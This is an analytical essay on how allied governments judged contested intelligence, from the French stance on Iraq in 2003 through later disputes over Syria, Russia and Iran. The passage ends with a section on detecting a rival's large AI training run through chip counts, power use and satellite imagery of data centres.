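Holmes thought French participation in the following weeks was possible but not probable. He judged that continued Iraqi deception and passive co-operation would "almost certainly" not change Chirac's mind. Iraq then became more co-operative, and the inspectors found no stockpiles. France stayed out, as Holmes had expected, and he was wrong only in thinking that the French would try to sound neutral.

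On this forecast, obstruction alone could have brought France into the war. If Iraq had blocked the inspectors, the French would have learned little about what it had, but they would have seen that inspections, Chirac's alternative to war, could not disarm it. Among the three questions, the event most likely to change French policy was therefore relevant mainly to the remedy.

Holmes warned that if weapons were found, the French were bound to argue, at least at first, that the discovery proved inspections were working and made war unnecessary. Chirac made a similar argument on 10 March, when he cited the destruction of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles as a reason to continue inspecting. Iraq had declared those missiles, however, so this was only a limited test of how France would have responded to the discovery of a hidden stock of nerve gas.

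Holmes expected a convincing find to overcome this argument only if Washington and London were clearly going to fight. He wrote that the French found it painful to think of being absent from an American war, especially one that succeeded quickly and left them on the wrong side of the debate. Staying out would have consolations if the Americans had few allies or the war went badly. A find would have won the Americans more votes and partners, making exclusion worse for France. It could therefore have brought Chirac into the coalition without persuading him that Iraq was dangerous.

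This also explains how the forecast fits with Holmes's message to London on 24 March, four days after the invasion began. He wrote that Chirac had never believed Saddam Hussein was "really a danger to us" and had agreed very reluctantly to each increase in pressure. Holmes's January letter had already said that Chirac did not really see Saddam Hussein as a threat and cared more about preventing war than about disarming him, so Holmes had not changed his mind.

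Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, doubted that a find would make a difference. He wrote in his diary for 22 January that Chirac was making it clearer than ever that he would oppose war "come what may, even with a smoking gun". Holmes's forecast deserves more trust, because he knew the French government better and gave his reasons. But neither of the events he thought might bring France in happened, so the forecast remains one diplomat's informed guess.

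If Holmes was right, disputed evidence only partly explains the French refusal. Even if Chirac had accepted everything in Powell's speech, he could still have argued for continuing the inspections, and probably would have. A public discovery by the inspectors, with an American army waiting on the border, might have been enough to change his position.

### Stability, terrorism and law

Chirac's fear of what a war would do to the Middle East is the best-documented reason for his opposition. In a confidential report in January, Holmes said that Chirac expected disastrous consequences for the Israeli–Palestinian peace process, for the image of the West and for terrorism, which the French considered the most urgent threat. Chirac also worried about the world economy and France's own recovery. He gave the same warning about terrorism in public on 10 March. Holmes repeated in evidence in 2010 that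 Chirac had feared the war would destabilise the region, according to the BBC's *Iraq inquiry told France saw invasion as 'dangerous'*.

Maurice Gourdault-Montagne, Chirac's diplomatic adviser, recalls Chirac making a more precise prediction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chirac Warned Bush against Overthrowing Saddam* summarises Gourdault-Montagne's memoirs, in which Chirac tells Bush in Prague in November 2002 that a war would hand Baghdad to Shiites close to Iran and strengthen Iran in Syria and Lebanon. He also warns of a wave of terrorism that would be hard to control. Gourdault-Montagne published this long after much of it had come true, and people often remember such warnings as more precise than they were. Holmes's letter includes the general fear but not the specific forecast about Iran.

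None of this depended on whether Iraq had weapons. If anything, an Iraq that did have them was a more frightening place to invade.

The authority of the Security Council also mattered to France. MERIP's *Letter from France* (2002) describes a two-step French plan. The Council would first send the inspectors back. If Saddam Hussein refused or obstructed them, it would meet again to decide what to do, if necessary in a second resolution. In October 2002 France circulated a draft that omitted the words "material breach", which many diplomats regarded as a hidden trigger for an American attack. In *Jacques Chirac's 'non'* (2004), the political scientist David Styan argues that this was settled policy. He traces the refusal of March 2003 to a framework the French government had established by September 2002, and counts the primacy of the Council among its long-standing principles.

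The French government probably saw Security Council approval as necessary for the Iraq war, but not for every war. France had joined NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 without a Council resolution. It also compromised over Resolution 1441. According to FPRI (2003), the French insisted throughout the negotiations on a further formal decision before any war. But Holmes told the Iraq Inquiry that they knowingly accepted a text that did not require a second resolution, because they mainly wanted the matter to come back to the Council for discussion.

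As a country with a veto, France also valued control of the decision for its own sake. Holmes thought Chirac wanted to preserve French influence by keeping the main decisions in the Council. The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, stresses his fear of American dominance and his belief in a world with several centres of power. It points out that France could have abstained, and finds the vehemence of its campaign surprising. Dislike of the war explains why France sent no troops, but not why its government toured the world to collect votes against the war. Concern about American power helps explain that campaign in a way that fear of regional chaos does not.

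### Voters and trade

Chirac's policy was popular. Holmes reported that by 10 March the press and public were firmly behind him, and openDemocracy notes that all but the extreme parties were united on the issue. Public opinion made it easy for Chirac to refuse and would have made joining the war politically risky, especially without UN backing. But this does not show that opinion caused the policy, because a determined leader could overrule it. Blair went to war although British opinion was hostile too. Manning had told the White House in January that over 60 percent of Britons would accept a war with a second resolution, but that support without one fell almost to single figures.

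Business with Iraq is a poor explanation for why France opposed the war to the end, although American critics often cite it. Brookings' *A Pas de Deux* reports that Iraq bought 0.12 percent of French exports and sold 9.6 percent of its oil to France, against 46.2 percent to the United States. Styan does find commercial as well as diplomatic interests behind the revival of relations between Paris and Baghdad in the 1990s. Commercial ties may have made French governments more sympathetic to lifting sanctions, and the trade figures don't include contracts that French companies hoped to win once sanctions ended. But if France wanted Iraqi contracts in early 2003, with an American invasion approaching, it had good reason to join the side that was going to run the country.

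### January 2003

According to Harding, the French concluded in January 2003 that Washington had already decided on war, and Dominique de Villepin, the foreign minister, confirmed this to Harding's newspaper. Gourdault-Montagne had gone to Washington to find out whether the decision had been made. He writes in his memoirs that he asked Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, what could persuade the Americans to abandon the war, and that she answered that Saddam Hussein would have to step down.

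The French were probably right that Bush had decided on war by January. Harding's sources in the White House dated the decisive moment to December, when advisers briefed Bush on Iraq's weapons declaration. Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Blair's office on 23 January that the Americans had "in effect" decided to use force. Powell later wrote that by January Bush no longer thought war was avoidable.

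This gave the French more reason to discount American claims about Iraq's weapons and less reason to bargain over the terms of a resolution. Holmes said in 2010 that they saw the British effort to obtain one as a "trap" that would give cover to a war and do nothing to prevent it. The invasion no longer depended on French participation, although France's vote could still affect the legitimacy of the war. When an interviewer later asked Chirac why he had not sent troops to increase the pressure on Iraq, he said that the Americans were exerting all of it and the British were "just making an additional contribution".

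Harding was unsure how far to believe the French account. Cheney had made the American position fairly plain in August 2002, and Harding thought anyone surprised in January had been naive. If the French had not been surprised, he suggested, they might be rewriting history to explain why they began campaigning so suddenly.

Historians date the turning point differently. Bozo (2016), in *A History of the Iraq Crisis*, draws on French archives and interviews with former officials in both countries, and dates the rupture to January 2003. Styan points to the policy framework of September 2002. Both can be right, since a government can set its conditions in September and discover in January that its ally will not meet them. But the choice of date matters for the dispute over evidence. On Styan's dating, France had set its terms before most of the American case appeared, while Bozo's allows that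 the autumn's negotiations could have ended differently. Even Styan thinks the final refusal was "far from inevitable", and Marfleet and Miller (2005) found that the collapse of the second resolution was among the outcomes that both France and the United States least wanted.

Holmes thought the decision to use a veto came later still. In his view, a hard line was already implicit in the position France and Germany shared in late January, but Chirac only began to see the attractions of a veto during February. Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, visited Paris on 5 March and left Chirac more confident that Russia would veto too. Chile and Mexico, two of the six undecided members of the Council, then put pressure on France. The French realised that they were unlikely to persuade the six to abstain unless France said openly that it would vote no. By this stage the French were concerned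 with how Council members would vote, and estimates of Iraq's weapons had little to do with their decision.

### "Regardless of the circumstances"

The British government blamed the failure of the second resolution on Chirac's television interview of 10 March. Chirac said the draft would probably not win nine votes, in which case the question of a veto would not arise. If some members changed their minds, France would vote no. When the interviewer asked whether this was his position in principle, he replied that, "regardless of the circumstances", France would vote no because "she considers this evening that there are no grounds for waging war" to disarm Iraq.

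Blair told the House of Commons on 18 March that France had promised a veto "whatever the circumstances", implying that nothing Iraq did could change the French vote. *Alastair Campbell at the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry*, a critical commentary, replies that Chirac did not say "never". On this reading, "the circumstances" meant the two possible outcomes of the vote, and the words "this evening" in Chirac's interview limited the refusal to the situation at the time. Chirac's other statements support this reading. In the same interview, he said that war would become "inevitable" if the inspectors reported that they could not guarantee Iraq's disarmament. A few days later he said that France would "refuse no solution, including war" if inspections failed.

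Both sides can cite Holmes. The day after the interview he told London that Chirac had gone out of his way to make his position "categoric", and that hoping for an abstention was "clutching at straws". In 2010 he told the Inquiry there had been "genuine ambiguity" about what Chirac meant. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if the first was about the draft then under discussion and the second about any future resolution. French readers could also have taken the remark as final, because *Le Monde*'s headline quoted the words about circumstances without the qualification.

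The narrower reading, which is more favorable to France, fits the transcript better. Even on that reading, no text could have satisfied both France and the United States that week, because Chirac also rejected any move from inspections to an ultimatum with a deadline, and the Americans wanted to go to war within days.

The interview alone did not defeat the resolution. A senior British diplomat, Peter Ricketts, had advised on 23 January that the votes were not there. On 12 March Blair told Bush that they should keep seeking a compromise, although he knew they would not get one, and that he would say publicly that the French had prevented a resolution. The same day Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, put the chance of success at one percent and told Powell that the effort would otherwise "simply be for PR". The interview still did some damage. Blair recalled in his memoirs that Ricardo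 Lagos, the president of Chile, was reluctant to take part in a vote that a French veto would make meaningless.

### Estimates and decisions in three countries

If disputed intelligence decided who joined, governments with alarmed intelligence services should have been more willing to fight than governments with sceptical ones. Canada's analysts were sceptical and it stayed out, as expected, but Germany refused to join even though its intelligence service was alarmed. Australia joined although its own agencies were divided.

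The timing of events weakens Canada's case, which otherwise looks like the best evidence that intelligence mattered. On 14 August 2002 Alex Himelfarb, Canada's most senior civil servant, sent Prime Minister Jean Chrétien a memorandum that treated an American attack as certain and described a Canadian position centred on the return of inspectors. Canada's analysts did not produce their co-ordinated paper on Iraq's weapons until the end of that month. In early September Chrétien told Blair that no country could invade Iraq without UN authorisation, and on 9 September he told Bush that Canada would need the Security Council's approval to take part.

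Chrétien told Bush that other countries would not accept an invasion without credible proof of Iraq's weapons, but his test for Canada was whether the international community approved, and he left it to others to judge the proof. When Bush offered to send intelligence experts to Ottawa, and later to come himself, Chrétien and his advisers preferred to receive the material through the usual channels, because disputing a president's evidence to his face would be uncomfortable. Eddie Goldenberg, a close adviser, remembered that intelligence was not a factor in the decision, though Sayle notes that he was always sceptical of it.

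Canada proposed a plan that could have taken it into the war. In February and March 2003 its ambassador to the UN, Paul Heinbecker, tried to win support for giving Iraq a list of disarmament tasks and a deadline. If Iraq failed to complete them in time, the Security Council would authorise force. Heinbecker thought Powell's presentation was "a load of crap". If the Council had adopted his plan and Iraq had missed the deadline, Chrétien would have faced a UN-approved war that his own analysts' work did not support and that 36 percent of Canadians opposed on any terms. His commitment to the UN could have outweighed his doubts about the weapons.

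The American request was also unusual. Rumsfeld told Canada's defence minister in January that he was not seeking Canadian troops for Iraq and would rather Canada concentrated on Afghanistan. The White House wanted Canada's public support for legitimacy. Canada, unlike some allies, could therefore refuse without weakening the invasion force.

Germany refused despite an alarming estimate, and Australia joined despite doubts in one of its agencies, so neither an alarming estimate nor an agency's doubts settles whether a government will join. Three countries are too few to show how much estimates mattered, or that they never did. The countries also differed in their dependence on the United States, their domestic politics and what the Americans asked of them, and any of these differences could have produced the same pattern.

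Comparing what intelligence services wrote with what governments did is also difficult because a prime minister may not read an estimate or may not believe it. The order of events is more informative. Schröder and Chrétien had both taken their positions by mid-September 2002, before the Americans and British published their main evidence, and neither changed position when it appeared.

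## Later disputes among allies over Syria, Russia and Iran

Iraq is an unusual case because the main claims about its weapons turned out to be false. Since then, American allies have had to judge other claims about a rival's weapons or plans, and several of those were right. These later cases can be compared with 2003 by looking at what one government claimed, what evidence it shared, whether its allies could check that evidence, what it asked them to do, and whether they stayed together.

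### The Syrian reactor

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the White House that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert. The Israelis brought dozens of photographs, many taken inside the building. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert then asked President Bush to bomb the reactor.

The Americans had some evidence of their own from years of following contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists, and from satellite images of a large, plain building near the Euphrates whose purpose they could not identify. Syria had added a light roof and thin outer walls, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how intelligence officials checked the new photographs. They matched the windows,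 doors and holes in the walls with satellite images, and traced a ventilation duct from the inside to where it came out. The CIA had never been able to check Curveball's story about mobile laboratories in this way.

Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with Bush administration officials, describes two further checks. The agencies gave the pictures to an outside analyst without telling him where the building was, and within days he identified it as a North Korean reactor. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told a group of his analysts to prove it was something else. They considered chemical weapons, rockets and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative they found was a fake reactor.

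Hayden reported high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been co-operating on nuclear matters for a decade. He had medium confidence that North Korea had helped build it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Analysts had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a warhead.

Despite the "low confidence" rating, Hayden thought the reactor was part of a weapons programme. He wrote in the Bangor Daily News (2011) that he had told Bush so because he could think of no other reason for Syria to take such a risk. The officials at the 2008 briefing said that the confidence level described how much evidence supported a judgement. An analyst may think a claim 90 percent likely and still have low confidence in it, because he has inferred it from very little and a single new report could change his mind. The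 Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted that officials could point to missing power lines to show that the reactor was not for electricity, but were much vaguer about why it could not be for research.

Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". The reason he gave Olmert points to a split over evidence, but he also had other reasons to refuse. Ynet, summarising his memoirs, reports that he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Zenko thinks Bush was mainly concerned about the risk to American interests from attacking another Muslim country. The Jewish Chronicle, drawing on the recollections of the former White House official Elliott Abrams, reports that only Vice-President Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the site.

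Bush preferred to expose the reactor at the UN and press Syria to dismantle it. Olmert answered that Israel would not accept a Syrian reactor and would act. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. American officials said Israel had neither sought nor received a "green light".

The United States and Israel therefore agreed about the building and largely about its purpose. They disagreed over how dangerous it was, which IsraelLED considered a threat to its existence, and over whether diplomacy could remove the danger. The dispute did little harm, partly because Israel could act alone and partly because both governments kept quiet. Washington waited until April 2008 to publish the evidence because it feared that publicity would push Syria into retaliating.

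### The chemical attack of August 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying nerve gas killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The American government wanted allies to join air strikes in response. The question was who had used the chemical weapons, since Syria was already known to have them.

Britain published its estimate on 29 August, the day Parliament debated the matter. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013) consists of a letter from its chairman, Jon Day, and a page of judgements. The committee thought it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack. It argued mainly that the opposition could not have carried out an attack on that scale and that the government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before. It also had "some intelligence" pointing to the government in this attack, but did not publish it. The committee had high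 confidence in all its judgements except the one on motive, and said it could see no obvious reason for a larger attack while UN investigators were in the country.

This document was more candid than the September 2002 dossier. It stated the main gap openly, and it came from the committee's chairman without a prime minister's foreword. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* still criticised it for not explaining the motive and for offering no scientific evidence. Readers could not assess the unpublished intelligence, so they had to rely on the committee for that part of the argument, as the Security Council had relied on Powell.

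They had much more evidence for the rest than the committee's judgment. Videos of the victims were public. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* reached the same conclusion with high confidence, and Washington gave key partners a classified version. On 10 September, Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) found that the evidence strongly suggested government forces were responsible. The allies' death counts differed widely. The BBC's *Syria conflict* gives the American count as 1,429 and the British as at least 350, but the difference caused no quarrel because the attack was an atrocity by either count.

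Britain nevertheless stayed out. The House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, although the motion accepted only that military action might be necessary and promised another vote before British forces took part. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and conceded that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible. The Labour opposition's amendment, which also failed, asked for "compelling evidence" of the Syrian government's guilt.

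Some members may therefore have voted no because they doubted the estimate. Many others feared another war in the Middle East or did not see what a few days of air strikes would achieve, and a single vote cannot separate these reasons. Cameron shared Obama's conclusion and wanted to act on it, so a dispute between governments over the evidence does not explain the split. France, which had led the opposition to war in 2003, was ready to join the strikes. Obama then asked Congress for approval, and a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons ended the plan before Congress voted.

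### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing one. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres.

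The missile's appearance does not reveal its range, so the allies could not settle this by looking at it. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said publicly that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain tests, and had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a violation alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. To accept this case, an ally had to believe that both tests involved the same missile, which it could confirm only with good tracking data of its own or access to American data. The Dutch government told its parliament that month that it could confirm the violation independently.

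On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers said the allies had concluded that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that violated the treaty, and that they strongly supported the American finding of a material breach (UK government, *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*). NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply* (2019) refers to nearly six years of American and allied engagement with Russia on the matter, so the allies had far longer to examine this claim than the few weeks between Powell's speech and the invasion of Iraq.

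Seligman and Gramer (2018), in *Trump and NATO Show Rare Unity in Confronting Russia's Arms Treaty Violation*, stressed how unusual this agreement was for an administration that often quarrelled with its allies. The agreement was only partial, as Trump had already announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and the Europeans feared a new arms race. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* describes a bargain in which allies led by Germany, who had pressed for one last attempt at diplomacy, agreed to declare Russia in breach, and Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply.

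Some of the unity may therefore have come from the bargain. A government that doubted the evidence could still have signed to keep the alliance together and make sure that Russia got the blame for the treaty's collapse. The Dutch statement suggests that the bargain does not fully explain the unity. Signing did not require any ally to send forces, and no ally could have kept the United States in the treaty by refusing.

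### The warnings about Ukraine

By early November 2021 Russia had 90,000 troops near Ukraine's border, and more were on the way. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) reports that American officials began sharing specific intelligence with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and European governments, and later with the public. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), France, Germany and EU leaders received "vast amounts" of intelligence. British services verified the American assessment of a large invasion from several directions and sent officials to brief the allies.

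Almost nobody disputed that Russia could invade Ukraine. Commercial satellite companies were selling pictures of the Russian camps. An unnamed German official told the Financial Times that Germany had the same intelligence assessment as the Americans and British, and that the Russians had everything in place, but asked "how do you interpret this information?" French officials thought the build-up was meant to put pressure on Zelensky. *French Intelligence Chief Resigns Over Failure to Predict Russian Intentions in Ukraine*, an article in the student newspaper The Caravel, reports that French military intelligence correctly judged that Russia could invade but did not believe that it meant to.

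War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) explains why intention was harder to judge than capability. Satellites can count troops and equipment, but to judge intention an analyst has to find actions that the rival would take only if it meant to attack. Massing a large army on the border is not such an action, because a government that is bluffing would also need to do it to be convincing.

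The troop build-up could do little to settle whether Russia would invade, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Russia was certain to mass its army if it intended to invade, and had a 90 percent chance of doing so if it wanted only concessions. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. Seeing the build-up would raise one ally's estimate of the chance of invasion from 20 to 22 percent, and another's from 70 to 72 percent. The two allies would remain 50 percentage points apart even if they counted the same tanks in the same photographs. Evidence six times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff would have raised the more doubtful ally's estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

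The French and Germans initially thought an invasion unlikely because they believed it would be a mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that the Americans had been right. His services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin had made the same calculation. The Independent's *France's military spy chief 'forced out after failing to predict Ukraine war'* reports that General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, lost his post within weeks of the invasion.

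The German foreign intelligence service is harder to judge. Its chief, Bruno Kahl, later said the service had been confident of a large invasion two weeks before it happened. On 16 February it told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but had not yet given the order. These statements are compatible, but Kahl was in Kyiv when the attack began on 24 February, so he can hardly have expected it that morning.

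In *EU Ambassadors Annual Conference 2022*, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell (2022), said that the Americans had kept saying Russia would attack and "we were quite reluctant to believe it". He also regretted that the EU had spent months before the war discussing a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers without sending one. Disbelief may have contributed to that delay, since a government that expects no war has less reason to hurry, but Borrell did not make that link himself.

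Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, remembered some of his European friends as still "very much invested" in diplomacy. He may have meant that they believed what suited their policy. Their beliefs could also have shaped their policy, since diplomacy looks more promising to someone who thinks the other side is bluffing.

Of these cases, Ukraine comes closest to a split that was truly about belief. Once the invasion settled the question, the doubters almost immediately joined in heavy sanctions and weapons deliveries. But Washington had not asked them to fight, and Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight. If the proposed action had been a war with Russia, agreement about Putin's intention might not have held the allies together.

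### Iran's uranium and Iran's intentions

Estimates of Iran's nuclear work have divided in a similar way. At the 2008 briefing on Syria, American officials said a weapons programme had three parts: material for a bomb, missiles to carry it, and the design of the warhead. They said that Iran had halted only its secret work on the warhead, and regretted that their published 2007 estimate had led reporters to think Iran had stopped much more.

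In 2025 governments broadly agreed about Iran's stock of enriched uranium but disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. The IAEA reported at the end of May that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work of reaching that level is done by 60 percent. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not revived the programme he suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

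Trump said that he did not care what Gabbard had told the Senate and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. On 22 June American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the war despite an estimate that Iran was not building a weapon, just as Germany had stayed out of the Iraq war despite the BND's alarming estimate.

Netanyahu's and Gabbard's statements contradicted each other less than they seemed to. Studies and experiments that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb can count as "steps" towards one, even if no leader has ordered its construction. Israel, which Iranian missiles could reach, had reason to act on such work because proof of an order might come too late for it to respond.

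Britain, France and Germany took no part in the strikes but did act against Iran. With the United States, they had proposed the 12 June resolution in which the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. In August the three governments began the procedure that restored UN sanctions in September. They based both measures on Iran's enrichment and on what it had failed to explain or let inspectors see. They could therefore act together without settling whether Iran's leader wanted a bomb.

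### The memory of Iraq

The error over Iraq affected American decisions as well as allied ones. Bush told his intelligence chiefs about the Syrian reactor, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." Hayden said the CIA had a poor record on the weapons programmes of "countries bordering the Euphrates River", and Zenko presents the competing teams of analysts as a response to that record. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that the intelligence agencies were unwilling to support another major military operation that depended on their reports.

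The journalist Bob Woodward's account of the 2007 meeting, discussed in Arms Control Wonk (2011), gives this argument some support. Woodward reports that Hayden stressed the low-confidence judgement to underline his uncertainty. In his own article, Hayden emphasises his belief that Syria was building towards a weapon. He may have conveyed both, but a listener who remembered Iraq was likely to notice the doubt more. Brookings probably exaggerates the effect on Bush, who had strong reasons of his own to avoid another war.

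Rivals also used the error against Washington. When the United States published its evidence about the reactor, the Syrian ambassador Faysal Hamoui reminded a Geneva meeting on nuclear weapons of American "falsifications" about Iraq, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA supported the American claim in 2011, concluding that the building had very likely been a reactor.

On 17 February 2022 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, took the warning about Ukraine to the Security Council, where Powell had spoken in 2003. He acknowledged that people would recall earlier failures, and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one" (Axios' *Blinken lays out Putin's playbook for Ukraine invasion at UN hearing* (2022)). Allies had a reason to trust him more than Powell, because he was not asking them to attack anyone. But his aim of preventing a war also made his claim harder to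 test. He said he would gladly be proved wrong, but if Russia had held back, Washington could have said its warnings had worked.

The evidence for Iraq's influence is much better for Syria in 2013 than for the French and German doubts about Ukraine. Cameron named Iraq as a cause of public distrust while the Syria debate was going on. Burkhard explained his services' mistake over Ukraine by the cost of an invasion, and Borrell did not mention Iraq when he admitted that Brussels had been reluctant to believe the Americans. Officials may prefer to describe a miscalculation rather than a grudge, so the memory of 2003 could still have made them slower to accept American claims about Putin's plans. But Britain had made the same mistake over Iraq as the United States, and its services agreed with the Americans in 2022.

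### Conditions for unity and division

| Case | Main claim | Evidence shared | Could allies check it? | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Syria was building a reactor for a weapons programme | Photographs, given privately to Washington | The reactor, yes; the weapons programme, barely | American bombing | Israel acted alone; the United States refused but did not obstruct it |
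| Syrian gas attack, 2013 | The government used nerve gas | Public summaries; classified reports to partners | In large part | Air strikes | Britain stayed out; France was willing |
| 9M729, 2014–18 | Russia had fielded a prohibited missile | Intelligence over several years; a public account of the tests | At least one ally said it could | A joint finding of breach | The allies agreed |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Russia would invade | Extensive private briefings; public warnings | The troops, yes; the intention, no | Sanctions and arms | Divided before the invasion, largely united after it |
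| Iran, 2025 | Iran was moving towards a bomb | IAEA measurements; Israeli claims about weapons work | The uranium, yes; the intention, no | Strikes; UN sanctions | Europeans stayed out of the strikes but led on sanctions |

Allies agreed more readily about things they could observe or measure, such as a building, a stock of uranium or an army, than about a leader's intentions. Time also helped them agree about the Russian missile, which they had years to study.

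Allies that agreed on the evidence did not reliably act together. The United States accepted that Syria had a reactor but declined to bomb it, and Cameron's government accepted the case against Assad but could not win Parliament's approval. Allies stayed together most easily on declarations and sanctions, while attacks divided them. This fits the joining model, since joining an attack usually places a greater burden on an ally.

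Five cases cannot establish the pattern, especially since they are not a random sample. They are well known because governments published intelligence or quarrelled in public, and a dispute that allies settled privately would leave little trace. The two cases that ended in the broadest agreement concerned Russia, which threatened the European allies directly, and neither required them to fight. The proposals to use force all concerned the Middle East. The region, the closeness of the threat and what the action demanded of the allies therefore varied together, and any of them could explain part of the difference in agreement.

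## Finding and measuring a rival's AI training run

In the disputes over Syria, Russia and Iran, allies agreed most easily about things they could photograph or measure. A training run is a calculation, so a satellite can photograph only the building where it happens. A government that suspects a rival of a large secret run has to establish whether the rival has enough chips, where they are, whether they are training a model or doing other work, and how many operations the run takes.

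Developers train large models on clusters of specialised chips. Analysts often measure a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is a useful example because it could train a powerful model but is no longer exceptional. *Google Omaha*, a profile of an American site by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026.

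### Counting chips

Very few companies can make frontier AI chips, so production is the easiest part to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. By their figures, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

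This remainder resembles the gaps in UNSCOM's accounts of Iraq's weapons. It puts a rough upper limit on the size of any cluster a rival could be hiding, but it is not evidence that one exists. A government that treated it as a stockpile would repeat the mistake estimators made over Iraq's missing materials. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal which building it is in or what it is computing, so a rival could carry out a secret run on chips it bought openly.

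Smuggled chips are harder to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but gives no source for the range. That would be enough for between one and ten clusters of 100,000 chips. Informants in the smuggling networks might help narrow the range, though dealers have little reason to keep honest records.

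Payments can also point to a training run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data centre's computing equipment at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power, so equipping a site with 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $5 billion. But a government that already spends heavily on computing could easily explain a payment of that size.

### Finding the building

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes this equipment as hard to hide.

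Three features together distinguish a large AI data centre from a factory or warehouse in a satellite image: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Substations in the United States usually stand in the open, but in China they are often inside a building, and in the United Arab Emirates operators may put them indoors because of the heat. An analyst who learned to recognise data centres from American examples could therefore overlook a Chinese one.

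Infrared images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run continuously.

The number of data centres to check depends on the size of the one being sought. *Compute at Scale* (2023), an industry study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centres above 100 MW, another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 in total above 0.1 MW. The industry has grown since then, and the 2023 figures for the larger sites probably left out many in China. Most data centres are not used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that other work accounted for over 80 percent of the industry's power use in 2024.

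The table shows how a cluster's outward signs weaken as it gets smaller. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations if every chip sustained 10¹⁵ per second. Scher and colleagues want to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, which is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

| H100 chips | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
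|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Large cooling plant, substation, transmission lines | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 116 days |

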